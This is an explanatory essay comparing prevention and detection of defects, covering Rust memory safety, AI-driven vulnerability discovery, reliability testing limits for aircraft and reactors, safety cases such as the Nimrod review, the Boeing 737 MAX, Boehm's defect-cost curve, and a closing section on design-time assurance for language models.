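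Safe languages don't prevent logic errors either, in which a program does the wrong thing without misusing memory. Kobzol (2026) points out in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that a programmer can forget to restrict an administrator's page to administrators in any language. Google found that the flaws in Android's Java code were largely of this kind, though generally less severe. A compiler can enforce a rule about memory because the rule is the same for every program, but it can enforce a rule about who may see a particular page only if somebody writes that rule in a form it can check.

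Even the memory guarantee depends on the compiler and on the standard library, the basic code that nearly every Rust program uses. Bugs in either can undermine the guarantee, even when the reasoning behind it is sound. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers using an AI scanner found memory-safety bugs in that library, and that programs with no unsafe code of their own could trigger some of them. In October 2026, a bug report revealed an 11-year-old flaw in the compiler. According to *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026), exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code, so accidental harm is unlikely.

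### How AI has changed the costs

Finding flaws in finished software used to take scarce experts a lot of time, but AI systems now find many cheaply, including some that older tools missed. Logic errors, for example, rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the tests found previously unknown flaws in macOS, Linux and the Rust compiler.

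The number of vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Microsoft fixed 622 in its July release alone. Many of the flaws were years old, so the rise does not mean that software suddenly got worse, but it does make vulnerability counts an even poorer measure of security. Android's monthly update fixed 25 flaws in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (The Hacker News, 2026, *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE*).

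Dealing with the flaws still takes a lot of time. Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. He stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026, after a flood of AI-written ones describing nonexistent functions and crashes. The reports have since become much better, so they take longer to handle, with each needing hours or days of serious assessment. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

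AI can also write patches, but less reliably. In one study, half of the AI-written security patches didn't work, as a co-author discusses in the interview *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026). Users must also install each patch, and a patch can break something else. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with flaws found by one AI model. They also report that a series of outages at large organisations in November suggested that rushed patches were causing failures.

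Delaying a patch has also become riskier. In InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so developers have less time to release a fix. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, has moved to updates every two weeks.

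AI is also reducing the work needed to prevent flaws. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to help rewrite an image-handling library from C into Rust. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists work on using language models for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such proofs could rule out some logic errors if the specification is right.

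The case for prevention has probably become stronger for new code, because preventing a flaw avoids assessing it and writing and installing a patch, the steps that now take the most work. For old code, easier detection makes patching more attractive relative to a complete rewrite. If AI cut the average life of a flaw from 2.5 years to one, a team that added no new flaws would remove more than 99% of the old ones in five years, up from about 86%. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in November 2026 that he saw signs that the number of AI-prompted patches had peaked. One would expect such a peak if AI tools were working through a backlog of old flaws faster than programmers were adding new ones.

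## Why can testing alone not show that an aircraft or reactor is safe?

Regulators want the worst failures of an aircraft or reactor to be so rare that nobody could run a test long enough to confirm it. Engineers also can't rely on fixing faults after they appear, because the first sign of a fault in a flight-control computer may be a crash. They therefore look for hazards while designing a system, remove the ones they can, and argue that the rest are under control. That argument can fail too, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX, where it depended on a wrong assumption about how pilots would react.

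### How long a test would take

US and European rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of an aircraft type. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that this means at most one per billion flight hours. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*), and each aircraft has many critical systems.

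Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through *t* hours without one is

e^(−λ*t*)

For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of passing. Setting the expression for that chance equal to 0.05 gives *t* = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. This is the rule of three used for sampling bags of saline, with hours in place of bags.

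| Target failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Ten aircraft flying non-stop for a year without a failure would only support a claim of at most about one failure per 29,000 hours. If a single failure occurs during the test, the test time required in the bottom row rises to 4.7 billion hours.

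Software can have a failure rate even though programs don't wear out. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program is either correct or incorrect. But its inputs from the outside world are unpredictable, so a hidden fault causes failures at unpredictable times.

Systems that act rarely are easier to test. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, while a reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong. Engineers can simulate the demands on a shutdown system much faster than they would occur in operation. About 30,000 simulated demands are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which is feasible. However, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look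 back at their earlier paper, that the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, and the proposed UK version of the EPR reactor needed one in a billion. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but that the main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program marking the results can detect failures.

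### Testing, repairing and testing again

Testers normally fix each fault they find, so a program should become more reliable as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how quickly these gains shrink. In tests of one military-style command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the program's current average time between failures. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause any. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

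Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six experimental programs to estimate when each would reach a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. For one program, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. The figures for the other five ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Extrapolating this far from a few data points gives only rough estimates, but even the shortest is far too long for testing to be practical.

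These calculations also assume that every repair works. A bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one, and testing can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a 1997 rule for counting the tests done before a repair. The rule keeps the failure on the record and assumes that the repair changed nothing, which is more cautious than forgetting the failure and starting the count again from zero.

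In one example, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who starts with no view about the system's reliability needs 4,602 successful tests in a row. One failure raises the total number of tests needed to 9,229, and three raise it to 18,481. An assessor who makes fewer assumptions about the system, and takes the worst case consistent with them, needs about ten times as many failure-free tests (46,861 in one version). Under some starting beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure.

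More tests don't help much if they resemble each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which other evidence is weak and a cautious assessor should become less confident as more tests succeed, because the successes may show only that the tests are alike.

### Could several programs check each other?

Aircraft makers protect against broken hardware by installing spares. If three computers vote on each command, one can fail without causing harm. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program from one specification.

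If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, then two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about one system failure in 90 million hours. Nobody would have to test the complete system for that long, because engineers could test each version over a manageable number of runs, around a million, and calculate the system's failure rate from the results.

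But the multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently. If they don't, the three programs could fail together as often as once in a hundred hours. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, so programmers working separately tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

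Separate versions of the software still improved reliability in experiments, but by much less than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. Measuring how much they help in a particular aircraft is impractical because joint failures are too rare to show up in a feasible amount of testing. Butler and Finelli describe a system whose versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who tested it for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure and could wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

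### What other evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know who built it, how, and how well the builders' earlier systems performed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics, which combine prior belief with test results, to work out how much this knowledge adds to the evidence from testing.

They start with an assessor who has no prior opinion. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

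*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Suppose an assessor wants even odds that the system will last a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. In the paper's example, the assessor must already give it a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test starts. The test raises that chance by only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence has to come from other sources.

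A good track record doesn't provide enough evidence of safety either. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an assessor with no other information should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%. Even this estimate assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how alike two software projects are.

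A different kind of belief turns out to be more useful. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, consider the probability *p* that the software contains no dangerous faults at all. If it does contain some, let *q* be its chance of failing on any one flight. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

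Only the second term shrinks towards zero as the flights add up. If inspection of the design and code justifies 99% confidence that there are no dangerous faults, the chance of a clean record is at least 99% however long the aircraft stays in service. The result is very different if the software is known to have a fault that causes a failure once in a million flights. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014, and the chance of completing that many without a failure would be practically zero.

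This is the best mathematical case for design-time assurance, since it shows how evidence about a design can support a claim that no practical test could. Its weak point is the estimate of *p*. Rushby and his colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many of 100 similar systems they would expect to ever fail, or counting how many had failed.

In case the software does have faults, certifiers also want evidence from operation. About 1,000 test flights are too few to support a prediction about hundreds of millions of flights, but they can support one about a small fleet's first six months. If those months go well, they provide evidence for the next six, with more aircraft. Bishop and colleagues worked out how fast a fleet of driverless cars could grow on this principle without exceeding a chosen level of risk. They also report that showing with 95% confidence that such cars cause no more deaths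 per mile than the average US driver takes 275 million miles without a death, but 69 million if the assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than that driver.

Evidence from operation is harder to use when the product keeps changing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises methods for applying a car's safety record to an updated version of the car. One of these methods assumes that the update was an improvement.

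### Removing a hazard before guarding against it

Engineers begin with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard for military equipment, requires them to consider hardware, software, users and the system's whole life from development to disposal. They rate each hazard by the severity and likelihood of the resulting accident. An accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, and the risk is still rated medium if its probability is below one in a million. Engineers can rate a hazard as eliminated only if they remove it entirely, not if they reduce the risk through training, warnings or protective equipment.

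The standard treats software differently because its failure probability is so hard to estimate. Engineers instead consider how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has over the hardware. Software that can act on its own, with no time for anyone to step in, needs the most rigorous development.

The standard then lists five kinds of remedy in order of effectiveness. Imagine an aircraft in which a duct carrying very hot air from the engines runs past a fuel pipe in a closed compartment. If the pipe leaks, the fuel could catch fire and destroy the aircraft. From best to worst, the engineers could:

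1. **Eliminate the hazard.** They heat the cabin electrically and leave out the duct, so leaking fuel has no hot duct to touch.
2. **Alter the design to reduce the risk.** They keep the duct but move it further from the pipe, or cool the air to below the temperature at which fuel ignites.
3. **Add a safety device.** A sensor detects fuel vapour and a valve automatically shuts off the hot air.
4. **Add a warning.** A fire alarm sounds in the cockpit, and the crew shut off the air themselves.
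5. **Rely on procedures and training.** Mechanics inspect the pipe's joints at fixed intervals, and crews learn to close the duct before refuelling in the air.

Each remedy down the list depends on more things going right. The valve helps only if the sensor works, the alarm helps only if the crew also respond in time, and the inspections help only if mechanics never miss a bad joint. Under the standard, engineers should avoid using the last remedy alone against a hazard that could kill. The first remedy also avoids the testing problem, because nobody has to measure the failure rate of a valve that the aircraft doesn't need.

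Removing one hazard can create another, though. Electric heating needs more wiring, which can start fires of its own, so the engineers have to repeat the analysis for the new design.

### More rigour where failure would be worse

For software, aviation authorities accept compliance with a guideline called DO-178C, which sets stricter requirements the more harm a failure could do. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives. Level B has 69, Level C has 62, and Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26. Developers must, for example, trace every requirement through the design to the code and the tests.

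Level A also has an especially strict testing rule, which requires developers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an alarm should sound if the landing gear is up, the altitude is low and the speed is low. Four well-chosen tests out of the eight possible combinations can show this for all three conditions. The tests check that the code follows its logic, but they can't reveal that the designers forgot a fourth condition.

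DO-178C does not require developers to show that their software meets the one-in-a-billion target. Its predecessors explained that no available method could give a trustworthy figure. Littlewood and Strigini described this position as requiring a very low failure probability and then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification", a summary that some people called a caricature. Supporters of the guideline have since cited Littlewood and Strigini's calculations to defend it, arguing that developers should not have to produce a number that nobody can. Other engineers reject probabilities for design faults altogether because they fear that invented figures will create false confidence.

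Industrial plants use IEC 61508, an international standard with four safety integrity levels. For a protection system that rarely has to act, the top level corresponds to a probability between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of failing each time it is needed. The standard recommends more rigorous methods at each higher level and highly recommends statistical testing at the top, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. But following these methods doesn't prove that a system has achieved its level's failure probability. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still could not agree on what compliance showed.

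British nuclear regulators ask for evidence that the developers did excellent work and, separately, for evidence from independent checks, including statistical tests. By the early 1990s, their guidelines also advised against assuming that any safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection has to add a separate system, preferably one that works in a different way. This seems the more honest approach, because it limits what the plant's designers may assume about software. It is also easier to apply to a reactor, which can have several layers of protection, than to an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

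Aviation accident rates have fallen for decades, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to all this rigour, because during that time airlines also had to report serious incidents and the industry learned from them. Rushby and his colleagues point out that nobody can judge a software standard by counting the faults it removes, because good developers should leave almost none for the final checks to find. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry has missed easier chances to learn, such as collecting figures on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

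### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers now write them. For the imaginary aircraft, the main claim might be that a fuel fire in the compartment is sufficiently unlikely. Two smaller claims could support it: that the pipe rarely leaks, based on maintenance records, and that the duct is cool during refuelling, based on temperature measurements. A critic can then challenge each step, perhaps by asking whether the records cover old aircraft as well as new ones. A checklist of good practices is harder to challenge because it contains no argument that following them would make this particular aircraft safe.

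On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most likely started when leaking fuel touched a hot-air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had written the aircraft's safety case, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined how they had produced it.

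The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, but it "missed the key dangers", according to an extract in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* recounts that the Haddon-Cave Review called the safety case virtually worthless as a safety tool. The review's main explanation, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, was that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to support a conclusion they had already reached.

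The 30-year record was evidence of safety, but not enough to justify skipping the analysis. If a long run without a disaster is the only evidence, the odds of another run as long are roughly even. Such a record also can't cover hazards that appear as an aircraft ages or as its owners modify it.

The review found faults like those in the Nimrod safety case in a significant proportion of the ministry's safety cases. Lord Cullen, who led an inquiry into a fatal rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, had already warned that safety cases were supposed to be "an aid to thinking about risk", according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. A bad safety case can be worse than none, because it gives false reassurance and takes up time that engineers could spend on the aircraft.

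Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 programs, sees a risk of confirmation bias in safety cases generally. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

### Safety as control of the whole system

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, also argues that the usual methods concentrate too much on parts that break. In her view, a system is safe if its controllers, which include people and organisations as well as computers, keep it within certain limits. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because the parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee.

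NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999, is one of her examples. When the lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement probably produced a brief signal from its touchdown sensors. The software registered this as a touchdown and shut down the engines while the lander was still in the air. Making the sensors or the computer more reliable would not have helped.

Engineers using Leveson's method therefore start with the control actions in a system, such as shutting down an engine, and work out when each would be dangerous. A controller may fail to act when needed, act when doing so is harmful, act too early or too late, or act for the wrong length of time. The engineers then look for what could lead the controller to make each mistake. Often the controller has wrong information about what is happening, because a sensor is faulty or because nobody explained how another part of the system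 behaves.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both problems contributed to the crashes of two 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

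Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated the hazard in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it with familiar controls. If Boeing had rated the hazard as catastrophic, the design could not have depended on a single sensor.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator. The simulation moved the tail but did not reproduce the sensor failure that could cause that movement. In the accidents, the bad readings also set off other warnings, including a control column that shook as if the aircraft were about to stall, and the pilots had to make sense of them all at once. Most MAX pilots had not heard of MCAS before the first crash because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

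A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. Boeing therefore had evidence against its assumption years before the aircraft entered service. Boeing had also made MCAS much more powerful during development, increasing the most it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

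Boeing had relied on human response, the weakest kind of remedy on the military standard's list, without giving pilots the training it requires. The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with a redesigned MCAS, which compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots must also practise dealing with MCAS in a simulator.

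## Do defects cost more the later they are found?

Software engineers have long taught that a defect takes more effort to fix the longer it stays in a project, perhaps a hundred times more once customers have the product. Companies use this claim to justify spending on prevention. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) call this the delayed issue effect and report almost no sign of it in 171 software projects. But they looked only at defects that developers fixed before delivery. Late defects can still be very expensive when the product is physical or the defect hurts someone before anyone notices it.

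### Boehm's curve

The claim that defects cost more the later they are found goes back to *Software Engineering* (Boehm, 1976), a survey of the field by Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American company TRW. He developed it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, with a chart that other writers have copied ever since. He used figures from large systems at TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs. On the larger projects, fixing a mistake at delivery cost about a hundred times as much as fixing it in the first stage, when the team writes down what the software must do. The chart showed a much smaller rise for small projects.

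In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, Boehm (1983) expected defects to cost more to fix later because each stage of a project builds on the one before. Suppose the requirements for a bank's software wrongly allow each customer only one address. While the requirements are still a draft, someone can fix the mistake by correcting a sentence. A year later, the database, screens, tests and staff manual may all assume a single address, and the team would have to rework them all and test the software again. Boehm added that on large projects most mistakes happen before anyone starts coding, so a team that relies on tests at the end will find most of its mistakes when they cost the most to fix.

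The reasoning is plausible, but nobody can check the numbers. Menzies and colleagues point out that the original studies did not publish their data points, and that two of them leave it unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money. According to TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013), Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about folklore in software engineering, argues that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, and that one of them found a ratio of 2 to 1 in the opposite direction.

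### Numbers without a source

Menzies and colleagues searched for the evidence behind later versions of the claim. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. They found only nine sources that drew on real projects, including Boehm's original four, and at least one of the other five seems to have been a survey of opinion.

Later writers often made the old figures look stronger. An IBM document cites the GTE, TRW and IBM studies for a saving of up to 200 to 1. It multiplies two ratios, both relative to the cost of fixing a mistake during coding, which are up to ten times less at the requirements stage and 20 times more during maintenance. Steve McConnell's *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs* gives a range of 50 to 200 times, which it credits to Boehm and a co-author, Philip Papaccio. A NASA paper from 2004 lists nine sources as studies of the effect, but Menzies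 and colleagues found that only Boehm's book contained real project data. Five of the others were invented examples or pen-and-paper exercises.

People attribute one set of cost figures to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Synopsys, a security company that sells tools for finding flaws early, has repeated them. Bossavit's research note *Rubric* traces the figures to a textbook by Roger Pressman, which put the cost of fixing a design mistake at 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman's source was a set of IBM course notes from 1981. The institute was a training programme, not a research body, and Bossavit could find no project data behind the ratios. Any such data would date from 1981 or earlier.

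A ratio with no traceable source could still be right, but repeating it adds no evidence. Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), he and Victor Basili wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, and explained that they had added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5 to 1.

Even accurate records can produce a misleading curve. CERM Academy objects that the usual measure, cost per defect, ignores fixed costs. Suppose every defect takes one hour to fix, and every round of testing takes 100 hours however many defects it finds. An early round that finds 100 defects takes 200 hours in total, or two hours per defect. A late round that finds five takes 105 hours, or 21 hours per defect. The cost per defect rises about tenfold, although each defect still takes one hour to fix. Removing more defects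 early makes the late figure even higher, because fewer defects are left to find.

### What 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues used records from projects run between 2006 and 2014 at 45 organisations, including banks, medical device makers and aviation companies. All the teams followed the Team Software Process, a management method that combines detailed planning with reviews and coaching. Two of the four authors worked at the institute that developed the method.

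Developers logged their working time in minutes, leaving out interruptions, and recorded the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers then divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. This cost-per-defect measure tends to exaggerate the time needed to remove defects in long tests that find few of them. That bias should have made it easier to find a rise at later stages.

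The table gives the median time, in minutes, to find, fix and check a defect.

| Stage where the mistake arose | Found in first review | Found in unit test | Found in integration test | Found in system test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Unit tests check one piece of code, integration tests check how the pieces work together, and system tests check the whole program. Across all the researchers' comparisons, only one increase passed their statistical tests. Mistakes from the planning stage took a median of 24 minutes to deal with in unit testing, three times the 8 minutes they took in an early review. A few very slow fixes would not affect a median, but the largest increase was also threefold when the researchers compared the times that only one fix in ten exceeded.

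This is strong evidence against a hundredfold rise during development, but weaker evidence that delay makes no difference. Fix times varied so much within each stage that a modest rise could easily have gone undetected, and integration testing has the highest median in every row of the table. In Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), Derek Jones plotted about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and found that the time to fix a defect grew roughly with the square root of the number of stages it had survived. On that curve, a defect that survives four stages takes only twice as long to fix as one that survives one.

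The projects were also small, with a median of 4,200 lines of code. The paper gives their median length as 46 days in one place and 61 in another. Boehm had already plotted a flatter curve for small projects. The teams may also have flattened their own curve by working carefully, since they removed 44% of their defects before coding began. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the effect of their method from that of modern tools, which make programs far easier to change than punched cards did. Menzies and colleagues accept that defects found later may still take more effort to fix in very large systems, in complicated designs and on badly run projects.

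Most importantly, the records stop at delivery. The researchers reply that the older studies had reported steep rises before delivery too, including a fortyfold rise by acceptance testing, when users try the software. Their data are evidence against that part of the old curve, but do not show what a defect costs after delivery.

People have been slow to accept this result. In the researchers' own small survey, 16 professional developers agreed more strongly with a version of the claim than with any of ten other supposed laws of software. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, a review of the paper, Wilson (2021) writes that he had taught Boehm's curve for over twenty years and now thinks it is wrong. All four undergraduate textbooks he still owned teach it.

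### When late repair is expensive

Some studies did find steep rises. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), the NASA paper with the list of nine "studies", also makes its own estimates for systems that combine hardware and software, such as spacecraft and military aircraft. If a mistake in the requirements costs 1 unit to fix immediately, it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and between 29 and more than 1,500 in operation. These figures are partly calculations rather than records of repairs, because one of the paper's three methods used a hypothetical project. Menzies and colleagues also mention reports from Toshiba and IBM that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery, but neither company released its raw data.

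Other large organisations saw little increase in repair time. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, some kinds of noncritical defect took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. The size of the increase may depend on what the repair involves, which would help explain why the results vary.

Physical products are an obvious case where defects cost more to fix later. Jones points out that a device containing software may have no suitable connection to the outside world, so the maker must visit the customer or ask for the device back. Neither is possible for most spacecraft. An internet connection removes much of this cost, but the maker must then protect updates from tampering, and Jones thinks easy updates tempt companies to ship products before fully testing them.

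Boehm's explanation, that a late fix also requires changes to dependent work, still applies when many parts of a system rely on one early decision. Designers can limit the damage by dividing a system into parts that depend little on each other. Boehm and Basili describe a million-line system in which good architecture kept the cost of most fixes down. Menzies and colleagues make a similar distinction for an aircraft carrier, where the ship's basic design may be too expensive to change but a team can revise the radar display software quite easily.

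In regulated industries, the need for approval adds to the cost of fixing a defect late. A drug company that wants to move outside its approved design space normally needs a new regulatory procedure, even for a simple change. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again 20 months after the second crash, even though much of the fix was a software change.

The last condition is harm that no repair can undo. The new version of MCAS came only after 346 people had died. Even in ordinary business software, defects that reach users waste workers' time, lose sales and lead to lawsuits. Boehm and Basili describe a commercial billing system for which such losses roughly equal the cost of developing and maintaining the software. In their model, highly dependable software costs about 50% more per instruction to write, but a low-dependability version of that billing system costs about three times as much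 to own overall. Prevention can therefore save money even if repairs cost no more late in a project than early on.

### When prevention pays

A company deciding whether to prevent a defect needs to distinguish the cost of repairing it from the cost of letting it escape. If the defect occurs with probability *p*, and a preventive measure would remove a share *r* of such defects, the measure prevents *r* × *p* defects on average.

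Without the measure, each of those defects would have met one of two fates. With probability *d*, the company detects it before release and pays the repair cost, *c*ᵣ. Otherwise the defect escapes and costs *c*ₑ, which includes any harm to users. If the measure itself costs *c*ₚ, it pays for itself on average when

*c*ₚ < *r* × *p* × [*d* × *c*ᵣ + (1 − *d*) × *c*ₑ]

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A defect occurs in one product in five (*p* = 0.2), and a measure costing 2 units would prevent half of these defects (*r* = 0.5). An escaped defect costs 1,000 units. The table shows the right-hand side of the formula, which is the most the company should pay for the measure.

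| Chance of detection | Repair costs 100 | Repair costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.9 (prevention pays) | 1.1 (prevention does not pay) |
| 90% | 19.0 (prevention pays) | 10.1 (prevention pays) |

If the company detects 99% of defects, making repair a hundred times cheaper reverses the decision, and it can let defects happen and then fix them. If it detects only 90%, prevention is still worth five times its price even with the cheaper repair, because nearly all of the expected loss comes from the 10% that escape.

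In this example, even if repair were free, the preventive measure would waste money only if the company caught more than 98% of defects. If an escaped defect cost 100,000 units instead of 1,000, that threshold would rise to 99.98%. Cheap repair therefore weakens the case for prevention only when detection is reliable enough, given the harm an escaped defect would cause.

The sterility test for saline is an extreme case, because a sample of 20 bags has about a 2% chance of detecting contamination that affects 0.1% of a batch. With *d* at 0.02 and the other illustrative numbers unchanged, the measure is worth about 98 units whether repair costs 1 or 100. A car maker that tests every engine is in nearly the opposite position for faults that show up at once and are easy for a mechanic to fix.

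The rule assumes that prevention introduces no new defects. It also treats a small chance of a disaster as equivalent to its expected cost, which a company that could not survive the disaster should not do. The cost of prevention also has to include the work of finding mistakes early, which Jones says advocates tend to overlook. People may be unwilling to read a long requirements document closely but happy to try a working program, so some mistakes are cheaper to find late.

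The probability of detection is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a company can count the defects it caught but not the ones it missed. If a repair only hides a defect from the test, the company also has to count that defect as an escape, so *d* is the chance that someone both finds the defect and removes it. If retraining makes language models cheap to repair, the case for prevention will depend mostly on *d*.

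## What would design-time assurance mean for a language model?

For a language model, design-time assurance would mean evidence gathered during training that the model will not acquire bad values, or that any it does acquire will stay under control. Developers already take most of the steps that drug makers do. They write down how a model should behave, choose its data and rewards, monitor its training and test it before release. But they can't yet predict a finished model's behaviour from how they trained it, so they have nothing like a drug maker's design space. For now, they depend heavily on confining, monitoring and testing models whose values they cannot be sure of.

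### Two arguments for building safety in

*You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, which applies Deming's advice to AI, argues that inspection suits AI even less than it suited factories. New models reach hundreds of millions of people within months, which leaves little time for corrections. An engineer can see a cracked weld, but even a model's developers can't read most of what happens inside it. The author wants technology that acts on the model's internal state, both in training and while it answers, to prevent failures from forming. The author's team is working on such a system, called ATLAS, but the essay does not explain how it works or report any tests of it.

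The essay's use of the Boeing 737 MAX is also doubtful. The author says Boeing patched a design flaw in the aircraft "at the inspection layer" with MCAS, documentation and pilot training. But MCAS was part of the design, and Boeing had analysed its hazards using a wrong assumption about pilots. The crashes are therefore better evidence that design-time assurance can fail. Remy Wehrung, the reader who replied to the essay, points out that aviation has also achieved exceptional safety through rigorous design, backup systems and certification. In his view, nobody can assume quality from a system's architecture, just as nobody can add it through inspection.

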